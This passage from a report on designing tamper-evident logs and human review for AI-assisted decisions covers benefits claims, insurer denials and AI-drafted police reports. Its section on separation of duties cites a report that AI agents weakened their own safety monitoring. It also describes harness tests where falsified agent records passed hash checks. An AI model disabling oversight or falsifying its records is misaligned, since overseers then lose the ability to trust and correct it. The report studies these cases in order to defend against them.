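A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until a single hash, the root, is left. With four entries, A to D, it works like this:

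1. Hash each entry.
2. Hash A's and B's hashes together to get AB, and C's and D's to get CD.
3. Hash AB and CD together to get the root, and send the root to the tribunal.

To prove later that C is in the log, the office supplies C, the hash of D and the hash AB. The tribunal hashes C, combines that with D's hash to get CD, combines CD with AB, and compares the result with the root it already holds. The tribunal learns nothing about the other three claims.

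Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof takes three hashes for 8 entries, four for 16, and 20 for 1,048,576 (2²⁰), which is about 20 years of claims at the benefits office. At 32 bytes each, those 20 hashes total 640 bytes. Proofs stay small even for much larger logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design by Crosby and Wallach that needed only 3 KB of proof for 80 million events.

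Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify trees of this kind for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. They also define a proof that a newer version of a log still contains all of an older one, unchanged. For a log of 2²⁰ entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes. But they warn that a dishonest operator can show different versions of a log to different people. The office should therefore send the same root to several recipients, such as the tribunal and its auditor, so that they can compare what they received. Website certificates may soon have a similar safeguard. Under *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, other parties check the issuer's log, sign it as well and can keep their own copies.

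### What an intact log cannot show

A hash chain or Merkle tree cannot show that an entry is true or that every event was logged. If the software logged that the caseworker had opened the payslips when she had not, the false entry would still pass the hash check.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of records of AI agents' work. These records normally come from the agent's harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. The researchers made one harness omit a message from its record in 14 runs and add an invented one in another 14. All 28 false records passed the harness's own hash-chain check, but a second log that the harness did not control exposed every one.

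Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. In one set of runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left some of the model's requests to use tools out of 19 of 28 records. The records looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only by comparing the records with the second log.

Careful reading catches far fewer alterations than comparing records with a second log. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records, panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. In a test with all the rules fixed beforehand, software that compared records with the second log reported 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. An earlier version had flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because of one harmless kind of text, so the comparison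 needs some tuning. The agents in the study were doing short coding tasks, and the rates could be different in a benefits office.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three such emails, but the mail server lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Until another record shows which happened, the auditor should report the question as undecided and name the missing record.

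Zhao also points out that such a statement is much easier to disprove than to prove. One well-documented email sent without approval disproves it, while proof requires an independent record that would have shown any exception. *Mandato* (2026), another design for logging agents, is therefore too optimistic in claiming that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. The auditor can verify that nobody has removed entries since the last outside timestamp, but not that every event reached the log.

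### Storing the entry before the decision takes effect

A crash can also leave an event out of the log. When software writes an entry, the computer usually holds it in memory before moving it to disk. If the office's system confirms a refusal and the power fails before the entry reaches the disk, the claimant gets a refusal letter but the log has no record of the refusal.

In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured the overhead of closing this gap. The prototype checks each AI request against a policy, logs the result and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record is safely stored.

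| When the software answers | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| After the policy check, with no record | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| With the record signed but possibly still in memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| After the record is on disk | 16.0 ms | about 242 |

Waiting for the disk makes the system more than 100 times slower. Much of the 16 milliseconds was queueing, because four streams of requests were competing to write in strict order. With one stream, the delay was about 4 milliseconds. At 242 a second, the benefits office could log a week's decisions in just over four seconds, so it has no good reason to skip the wait. A service that handles thousands of requests a second may decide to accept some risk of loss, but its receipts should then state that the records are not yet safe.

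If a write to the log fails, Beshane's prototype stops altogether, because continuing would leave a gap in the sequence. At the benefits office, that would also stop payments to people who need them. The office could hold refusals until the log works again, but let payments continue and record them temporarily on another machine.

Receipts are also useful to claimants. If each refusal letter included one, a claimant could later demand the matching log entry and use the receipt to disprove any claim by the office that the entry never existed.

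The measurements come from one computer running one simple policy, and they would change with faster or slower disks. A record on a single disk can still be lost in a fire, so the office needs a copy in another building. Beshane also does not cover an attacker who controls the software, signing keys and log together. Beshane acknowledges that an earlier paper on the same system reported performance that its released prototype did not reproduce, so the office has good reason to ask any supplier for a demonstration.

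### Separating the log from the system it covers

Separation of duties means dividing work so that nobody can both do something and hide it. The system that makes or recommends decisions should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them, or switch off logging. This matters more as agents gain wider permissions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

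Moving the log to another server achieves little if the same administrator controls both servers. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a reviewer must still trust the operator if the operator controls the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) observes that Amazon's cloud logging service can check its logs for changes, but that relying on this check requires trusting Amazon, so it doesn't help in a dispute with Amazon. The benefits office is more likely to have a dispute with the supplier of its model than with Amazon, so it should not rely on that supplier for its only log.

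Buyers will probably have to arrange the separation themselves. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every kind of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records. The office already has some candidates.

| Event | Second record | What a mismatch could reveal |
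|---|---|---|
| A claim arrives | The mailroom's count of applications | Claims that never reached the log |
| The model recommends refusal | The supplier's copy of the request and answer | An altered or missing recommendation |
| The caseworker opens a payslip | The document store's access log | A false entry about what she opened |
| The office refuses the claim | The printing service's list of letters | A refusal without a log entry |

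The supplier's copy can be very good evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's copies of 708 requests and answers, and every one matched their second log exactly. However, these records are independent only if the team that runs the claims software cannot edit them. If one director controls the mailroom, the document store and the log, the roots held by the tribunal and the auditor remain important.

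### Who else might use the log

Reviewers can use a log to explain a refusal only if the log contains a lot of information about the claimant. The prompt alone may include her payslips, her bank statement and a caseworker's note about her health.

Opponents in a lawsuit can demand such logs. Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, advises lawyers that courts are treating AI records like any other electronic records. In the copyright case against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to produce millions of ChatGPT logs, and a judge upheld the order in January 2026. The court considered anonymisation and a protective order enough to reduce the privacy risk. Earlier in the same case, it had refused OpenAI's request for the New York Times' logs of its own AI use. The newspaper argued that it would have to review more than 80,000 entries, which the court estimated would take at least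 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. But the court refused mainly because those logs were not relevant to the central issue, so an organisation can't rely on the size of its log to avoid having to produce it.

The supplier's staff and contractors may also be able to read stored prompts. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users are suing OpenAI, alleging that "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent. The allegation is unproven, but the office should find out who can read its prompts before it sends any payslips to a supplier.

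Caseworkers have privacy interests too. The log shows when they opened each document and how long they took, so a manager could use it to rank them by speed. That would be unfair to careful staff and make the log less reliable, because caseworkers would learn to open payslips without reading them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the EU's board of data protection regulators, restate the rule that organisations may use personal data only for specified purposes and compatible ones. The office could specify that it uses the log for appeals, reviews of particular decisions and tests of its warnings, and rule out speed rankings.

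### Full text, redacted text or hashes alone

The office could reduce these risks by logging less of the text. It could remove names, addresses and account numbers, or log only a hash of each document. Both options make some questions harder to answer.

| What the tribunal asks | Full text | Redacted text | Hash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the March payslip list back wages separately? | Can answer | Can answer if that line remains | Needs the original file |
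| Did the payslip belong to this claimant? | Can answer | Usually cannot answer | Needs the original file |
| Did the model misread the payslip? | Can answer, with the model's output | Can answer if the relevant lines remain | Needs the original file and the output |
| Is this file the one the model received? | Can answer by comparing them | Can compare only the remaining parts | Can answer |

A hash alone is of little use to the cleaner. If she brings her paper payslip to the hearing and someone scans it again, the new file will have a different hash, even though the payslip is the same. The office should store both the text and the hash, because the hash is useful for showing that a stored file has not changed.

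A hash can also reveal the value it was made from. Someone who finds the hash of an income figure can quickly compute the hash of every whole-pound amount up to £5,000 and see which one matches. A salt, a long random value added to the input before hashing, prevents such guessing as long as it stays secret. The EDPB still counts a salted hash as personal data. However, it notes that once the organisation deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided the salt has not leaked and the hash function remains secure.

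For benefits refusals, the office should keep the full text for as long as anyone can challenge the decision, and give redacted copies to people who don't need to know who the claimant is. The office should also check the redactions, because software that removes every amount of money would remove the evidence about back pay.

### A scheme for access and deletion

The office should encrypt each claim's text with a separate key, and a team that does not run the log should hold the keys.

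| Who | What they can read |
|---|---|
| Caseworker | Her own entries, to which she can add a correction |
| Supervisor | The full entry for a sampled or disputed claim, after giving a reason |
| Auditor | A redacted sample, with the full text where redaction hides the answer |
| Claimant and tribunal | The full entry for that claim |
| Log administrator | Record numbers, times and hashes, but no text |
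| Supplier | Redacted examples of faults |

The system should log each reading too, so that a supervisor who looks up a neighbour's claim leaves a trace.

Deletion seems to conflict with a hash chain, because removing an entry breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* solves this by keeping the sensitive text outside the calculation. Its chain covers the decisions and hashes of the content, so the operator can erase the encrypted text and the chain still verifies. The benefits office could adapt this design:

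1. Put only a random record number, the time and a salted hash of the full entry in the chain. Keep the encrypted text, the salt and the list that links record numbers to claims elsewhere.
2. Set a deletion date that meets any legal minimum and leaves time for appeals. Suspend deletion for any claim under appeal or relevant to a lawsuit.
3. On that date, delete the text, its key, the salt and the line in the list. Deleting the key also makes any encrypted backups unreadable, unless someone has copied the key.
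4. Delete unencrypted copies, such as email attachments and exported spreadsheets, and have the supplier delete its own.
5. Log the deletion by record number and date only. According to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for logging too much information about requests for erasure.
6. Restore a backup from time to time, to confirm that deleted claims are unreadable and that the chain still verifies.

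After deletion, a reviewer can confirm that the office logged a decision at a certain time and later erased the text, but can no longer find out why it refused the claim.

An organisation can correct a log entry by adding a new one, which keeps the history intact. The EDPB accepts this in some cases, but in others the organisation must erase the wrong data.

It is legally uncertain whether the remaining hashes count as anonymous data. The EDPB wrote its guidelines for blockchains, which are hash chains copied across many parties, so they apply only partly to a chain that one organisation controls. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a law firm's commentary, criticises the final version for giving too little guidance on when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. The office can limit the problem by starting a new chain each year and deleting the old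 one once every claim in it has passed its deletion date.

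## Reviewing the record

A trustworthy log helps only if someone reads it, and organisations sometimes don't until something has gone wrong. *Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, a booklet from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a Florida hospital company that logged every patient record its staff opened. From late 2009, an emergency-room employee searched the records for people hurt in car accidents and sold their details to a manager of chiropractic clinics. Nobody noticed for more than a year and a half, even though someone using his password viewed summaries for more than 763,000 patients, compared with the 12,100 that colleagues in the same job normally accessed.

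In July 2011 the hospital dismissed the employee for opening the record of a murdered doctor, but it did not check what else he had opened. The manager then recruited the employee's wife, who also worked at the hospital. A month later a nurse complained that a stranger had phoned about her daughter's accident, and the hospital finally examined the log. The log was excellent evidence. It showed that the employee had viewed most screens for less than a second but had spent longer on those of accident victims, and payroll records showed that he was at work at those times.

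CMS also cites a 2013 Minnesota survey in which about 34% of hospitals and 57% of clinics monitored and audited unauthorised access in response to alerts from their record systems. Some of the other hospitals and clinics may have audited without alerts. No comparable survey seems to exist for logs of AI-assisted decisions, so it is unclear how many of those logs anyone reads.

### How many claims to check

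Suppose 10 wrong decisions remain among the benefits office's 1,000 a week, and a supervisor redoes 100 claims chosen at random. The chance that the first wrong decision falls outside the sample is 900/1,000. If it does, the chance that the second does too is 899/999, and so on down to 891/991 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.35, so the supervisor finds nothing wrong in roughly one week in three.

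| Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one of the 10 | Time, at 15 minutes a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 12.5 hours |
| 100 | 65% | 25 hours |
| 200 | 89% | 50 hours |
| 260 | 95% | 65 hours |

A check that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Even with 28 wrong decisions among the 1,000, a check of 100 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. But the office doesn't need 95% certainty every week. If it checks 100 claims a week for four weeks, the chance of missing every error falls to about 1.5%.

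The supervisor should redo each claim from the original documents before looking at the recommendation or the decision, because later reviewers are also susceptible to automation bias. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, also starts by establishing the answer independently.

### Random, risk-based and complaint-led checks

Random checks find errors slowly because 99 of every 100 claims are decided correctly. In risk-based selection, the office checks the claims most likely to have been decided wrongly, such as the 78 a week that the strict warning setting flags. In complaint-led selection, it checks the decisions that people appeal. Suppose that six of the 10 wrong decisions are on flagged claims, that eight of the 10 are refusals, and that one in 20 wrongly refused claimants appeals.

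| Selection | Claims checked a week | Wrong decisions found, on average | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 1 | Nothing is out of reach, but rare errors turn up slowly |
| Risk-based | 78 | 6 | Errors on unflagged claims |
| Complaint-led | Those under appeal | 0.4 | Wrong payments, and refusals that nobody appeals |

Risk-based selection is the most efficient, provided the flags are good. It is hard to guess from a model's accuracy alone how much checking is enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. Perhaps the second system gave better signs of which answers to doubt.

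Complaints often reveal problems that nobody was looking for, as the nurse's did in Florida, but they are a poor guide to the number of errors because the people who complain are not typical. According to the news organisation ProPublica, a US congressional committee noted that members of the insurer Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of the refusals they appealed were overturned. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% figure can't be applied to all refusals. Some of the refusals that nobody appealed may still have been wrong.

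The office still needs some random checks because the other two methods can't reveal the errors they miss. If it checked only flagged claims, it would find six errors a week, conclude that its flags worked well and never learn of the other four. With 100 checks, it could sensibly review all 78 flagged claims and 22 drawn at random from the remaining 922. The random checks have only about a 9% chance of finding an error in any one week, but about a 70% chance over 13 weeks. Each error they find represents about 42 errors among the unflagged claims, since the office checks only one in 42 of those claims.

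The office should use random numbers to draw the sample after the decisions are made, and log which claims it picked. If caseworkers can predict which claims a supervisor will read, or a supervisor can swap an awkward claim for another, the sample no longer represents ordinary work.

### Signs of inattentive review

Redoing a claim tests whether the decision was right, but a caseworker who reviews carelessly can still reach the right decision, because most of the model's recommendations are right. Reviewers can use the log to measure how carefully caseworkers check in several ways, but each measure can overstate or understate their care.

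| Measure | Why a careful caseworker may look careless | Why a careless caseworker may look careful |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the claim | She is experienced, or the claim is simple | She left it open during lunch |
| Sources opened | She already knew the document from another screen | She opened the payslip and closed it unread |
| Agreement with advice later found wrong | The error was hard, or the proof arrived later | Few of her claims contained an error |
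| Response to planted errors | The planted error was unusually subtle | She recognised the test |

Improving the screen can also make a measure unreliable. If the office displays the payslip beside the income figure, which makes checking easier, the log will show that every caseworker opened the payslip on every claim, even if they didn't read it.

How often caseworkers agree with wrong advice is the most relevant measure because it measures overreliance directly, but an office must check many claims to calculate it. Among 260 claims chosen at random, only about 13 would have a wrong recommendation. With five caseworkers, that is two or three each, far too few to compare them fairly.

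Very short review times are more informative than long ones. Nobody can read a payslip in one second, but a reviewer who has a claim open for ten minutes may be working carefully or taking a phone call.

### The records of Cigna's doctors

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, whose PxDx system compared the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis codes. When the codes did not match, a doctor employed by Cigna signed the denial. According to the records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with about 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute on each claim.

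Former employees said that doctors signed claims in batches, so the average may not describe how long anyone looked at a single claim. One told ProPublica that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Even without timings, the number of denials can show how little time a doctor had for each claim. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. If she had worked eight hours a day for 40 days and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

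Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled but, as far as the reporting shows, did not treat their speed as a warning. It estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so complaints would have revealed little. Seven months after his vitamin D test, one patient who appealed, himself a doctor, persuaded an outside reviewer that the test was medically necessary.

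Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and said that PxDx was simple software, not AI or an algorithm. In a longer statement, Cigna said that it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost procedures, automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked this way, and let doctors resubmit a refused claim with an updated code. It added that its medical directors review the claims where codes don't match. Citing the 94% figure doesn't answer the criticism, which was about how doctors reviewed the other 6%. Cigna's point that the task is simple is stronger. If a rule depends only on whether two codes match, a doctor's signature may add very little, but then the record should show that software applied the rule.

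Patients sued, and in March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the judge rejected the reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what the doctors did.

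The records also led the US District Court for the Eastern District of California to dismiss three patients' claims about the use of PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal generates a separate letter and that these patients had none on file, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes the same difficulty in other lawsuits, where insurers deny that an algorithm handled the claim. People outside the company can rarely prove otherwise without its logs.

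In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx but denied that it was an "algorithm" and denied the allegation about 1.2 seconds. By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in which both sides asked for more time. The timetable then set the trial for November 2027.

### What clicks and pauses reveal

More detailed logs might distinguish careful from careless work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who worked with a chatbot. The participants ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and to defend it when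 challenged.

For the summary and the trip, the researchers scored overreliance by how much of the false information ended up in a participant's answer. For the ranking, they compared each person's accuracy with and without the chatbot. Software then grouped similar stretches of behaviour, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds, and they looked for groups with unusually high or low overreliance.

On the trip task, people who overrelied typically pasted text five or six times a minute and left it unedited, while those who relied less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. On the ranking task, people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot before placing each item, while those with low overreliance read its answer and then finished the ranking themselves. On the other two tasks, people with low overreliance often read the instructions carefully before asking the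 chatbot anything.

These patterns are plausible but not ready to be used to judge staff. They differed between tasks, and some came from fewer than ten people. Liu and colleagues point out that a 15-minute time limit, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a predictive model. A caseworker may also paste a lot because a form requires it.

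Pauses are one such signal that can easily mislead. Liu and colleagues found that nine people who paused for a long time before writing to the chatbot tended to overrely on it. Some participants with high overreliance raised doubts, but its replies persuaded them otherwise. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern among 36 programmers. They completed coding tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not catch. Those who fixed the defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

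Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that slowing people down would help them find more defects. Confidence was not a useful measure, because people rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished fixed defects from missed ones.

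Ratings of thoroughness were slightly better, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared ratings from the same person. Among 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, the average rating was almost a point higher for the defect they fixed. The office could therefore ask a caseworker which of her claims she checked least carefully and review those, as long as the answers never count against her.

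### Planting known errors

The most direct way to test human review is to give caseworkers some claims with known errors and count how many they catch. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this approach with checklists, which might include an item on whether overseers know they tend to trust AI too much. An organisation can tick that item even if its staff never catch an error.

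The result depends heavily on which errors the office plants. In the programming study, the share of people who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Omissions are especially easy to overlook when designing a test. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, reports that they may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot, because clinicians have to notice what isn't there. The office should therefore test for missing payslips as well as wrong figures, and base the planted errors on those found in its random checks.

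Small tests are also too imprecise to rank people. A caseworker who catches 16 of 20 planted errors scores 80%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The office can combine all five caseworkers' results to judge its process, and use individual results for private feedback.

The protocol in *Known Good, Known Bad* includes comparing neutral conditions with an explicit audit. The office could adapt this step to help find out why caseworkers miss errors, by testing them both in ordinary work and after telling them to look for errors. If caseworkers miss the back pay in ordinary work but find it when told to look for mistakes, they know the rule and need more time or a better prompt. If they miss it both times, they may not know the rule. Test claims must use invented claimants, and the software must stop these claims before they produce a payment or a refusal letter.

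### Software that reads the logs

Software can read every log entry, which no supervisor has time to do. A simple query could find every refusal where the caseworker didn't open a payslip that mentions back wages. The query needs no AI, but somebody has to know about the problem before writing it.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a more ambitious automated observer for a system of AI agents. It checks daily for every known pattern of plausible-looking failure, whereas earlier failures had gone undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. However, it found none of the four failures held back to test whether it could recognise new kinds, though four is too few to estimate its ability precisely. People examining the output from a user's perspective had caught about 70% of the earlier incidents, and the authors want to keep human attention for new problems.

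A language model might detect more problems than fixed rules do, but it can miss the same errors as the model it is checking. The office could use one to rank claims for a supervisor to read, as another form of risk-based selection. The random sample would then test both this software and the caseworkers.

### Telling people that someone has read the log

A review can change behaviour only if its results reach the people concerned. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a hospital trial involving 444 employees whom a monitoring system had flagged for opening patient records without permission. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night, saying that it had identified the access and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. Four of them (2%) did it again during the seven-month study, compared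 with 90 of the 225 (40%) who got no email.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but the report of the trial has problems. The paper calls the trial "nonrandomized" but also says that the hospital randomly selected who received the email. The registry entry, as reproduced by Veeva, lists it as randomised. The paper's methods section includes a sentence about Medicaid costs that seems to belong to another study. Culbertson led Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring, so he had a commercial interest in the result.

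The trial also studied snooping in patient records, which staff know is wrong, rather than AI advice. In the group without an email, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient's record as the earlier violation. A caseworker who misreads a payslip needs to learn the rule about back pay, and she won't learn it from an email telling her only that someone noticed her mistake.

The office can reasonably copy the speed and the detail. It could tell her in a message the next morning that she refused a claim without opening the March payslip, that the payslip lists back wages, and that the claim is open again for her to correct. The message would also show her that somebody reads the log, which may encourage her to take more care with other claims.

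Dissanayake and colleagues found some support for this kind of feedback. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier work turned out. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. The effect of seeing a failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with an obvious defect, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These samples are small, but the results suggest that an annual training day is a poor substitute for regular feedback.

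### Changing the warnings, training or model

The pattern of errors should determine what the office changes.

| What the review finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| The model counts back pay as regular income on many claims, and no warning appears | Correct the model or its instructions, and add a check for back pay in the meantime |
| The warning appears, but caseworkers don't open the payslip | Reduce the caseload, then improve the warning's position or trigger |
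| Caseworkers open the payslip and still count the back pay | Train them on the rule, using real examples of the mistake |
| Caseworkers often reject sound recommendations | Narrow the warnings, and show which kinds of claim the model handles well |
| One caseworker makes most of the errors | Compare the difficulty of her claims with her colleagues', then give her feedback |

If the model keeps making the same mistake, correcting the model is usually better than training reviewers to catch it. Where training is needed, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases where the AI is known to be wrong. It also recommends that overriding the system should not hurt the careers of staff who are judged on how much they process.

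The office should make one change at a time and test each with planted errors, as it would test a new warning, because random checks alone would take too long to show an improvement. If a change halved the wrong decisions from 10 a week to five, the office would find about 13 errors in weekly samples of 100 in the quarter before the change and six or seven in the quarter after, and that difference could be due to chance.

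A review should also help people whose claims have already been wrongly decided. When the tribunal finds that the office counted the cleaner's back pay as regular income, the office can search its log for every other refusal where a payslip listed back pay. It should redo those claims and pay what it owes, including to people who never appealed.

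## Two cases from policing

American police use AI to draft reports and to identify suspects. For both, they rely on safeguards like those at the benefits office, but here a mistake can put someone in jail.

Ferguson (2025) notes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that police reports are often the only official account of an incident, and that they shape decisions about detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. Nearly all US convictions come from guilty pleas, as Fradella and White (2026) point out in *AI is writing police reports*, so in most cases nobody questions the officer about the report in front of a jury.

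### How Draft One writes a report

Draft One is an AI report-writing tool from Axon, which also makes body cameras and Tasers. Hundreds of US police departments use it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. The camera's audio uploads when the officer stops recording, and software transcribes it.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the level of charge and whether anyone was arrested.
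3. The officer can speak or type extra details.
4. A language model writes a narrative from the transcript and those details, with bracketed placeholders where information is missing.
5. The officer edits the draft, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it in detail, and copies it into a report or submits it to a supervisor.

The model processes only words, not the video, so a gesture that nobody mentioned will be missing from the draft unless the officer adds it.

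Axon offers several safeguards against careless review. Departments can switch off or adjust most of them, and an officer can get past each one without checking any facts.

| Safeguard | What it requires | How to satisfy it without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | Remove planted nonsense, such as a spy network of trained squirrels | Skim for nonsense |
| Minimum change | Change 10% to 40% of the words | Move words around |
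| Placeholders | Replace or delete each one before submitting | Delete them |
| Blocked incidents | Write the report by hand for felonies and arrests, unless the department allows drafts | Enter a different type of incident |
| Signature | Type a name under the statement | Type the name |

The squirrels are planted errors, but they make a poor test because a false sentence in a police report usually looks like the sentences around it. Officers can also meet the minimum change by accident. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* notes that officers routinely edit drafts for style and formatting, and those edits count towards the total. The log does record the incident type entered with each request, so a supervisor could spot an officer who changed the type to get around a block.

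Two smaller details in the guide are more worrying. An officer can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the software asks for a signature. And when a department creates a new user role, people in that role can by default read transcripts and generate drafts but not watch the video. Unless an administrator changes this default, these users could sign for a report they can't check against the footage.

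*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, a 2025 paper on another drafting system, describes a stricter approach to placeholders, in which officers must edit each one before they can continue. This is meant to limit automation bias, but an officer could still fill in all the blanks and overlook a false sentence between them.

### The missing drafts

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. The draft disappeared once an officer pasted the text into a report and closed the window. The log recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the software had written or what the officer had changed.

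Departments could not always tell which reports involved AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for "Draft One", which appeared in a notice it required at the end of each report. According to EFF's longer report, a sergeant in Frederick, Colorado, said his department could isolate its AI-assisted reports while the automatic notice was on, but not after turning it off. Other departments also turned safeguards off, according to Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), which drew on an investigation by Mother Jones.

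An Axon product manager said the company did not store drafts "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. An Axon director compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report while typing it. EFF replied that a typed draft is one person's work, whereas a Draft One report combines the software's work with the officer's.

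EFF has the stronger argument. If an officer types a false sentence, there is no doubt about who wrote it. Axon's guide gives a more reasonable explanation, which is that leaving drafts in the browser avoids storing police reports outside a department's own records system. That is a real privacy concern, but a department could address it by keeping drafts in its own system.

EFF also concluded that there was "no meaningful way to audit" the tool. That is slightly overstated, because anyone with the footage could still check whether a report was accurate. But they could not find out whether the software or the officer had introduced an error, or how many errors officers had caught.

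A year earlier, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told Fortune (2024) that prosecutors never want an officer to testify, "The AI wrote that, I didn't". Without the AI's draft, nobody can check whether an officer who says this is telling the truth.

### What SB 524 requires

California passed SB 524 in October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers narratives that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, according to AWAttorneys' *SB 524*. AGORA's *California SB 524*, a copy of the enacted text, sets out four main requirements.

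The report must name every AI program used and carry a prominent notice that AI wrote it in full or in part. The enacted text allows the notice to appear either on every page or within the body of the report, so a reader who receives only one page may not see it. Many summaries, including Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, describe the notice as appearing on every page.

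The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. This one signature covers everything at once and has the same weaknesses as the caseworker's sign-off.

The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". An earlier version of the bill would have required departments to keep all drafts, according to the California Legislature's digest. The narrower rule does not cover later drafts, which an officer can generate after adding details. If a mistake first appears in the second draft, the record will not show whether the software or the officer introduced it.

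The department must keep an audit trail that records who used the AI and which video and audio it drew on. The trail does not have to include the officer's edits, the time spent on them or whether the officer watched the footage.

The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. This protects an officer who corrects the AI, because a lawyer can't present a deleted sentence as something the officer once said. The officer is responsible for whatever remains in the signed report.

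The enacted text sets no penalty for departments that ignore these rules. It also does not require anyone to send the first draft to the defence, so a defence lawyer has to know the draft exists and ask for it. The California Public Defenders Association supported the bill. Its director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors.

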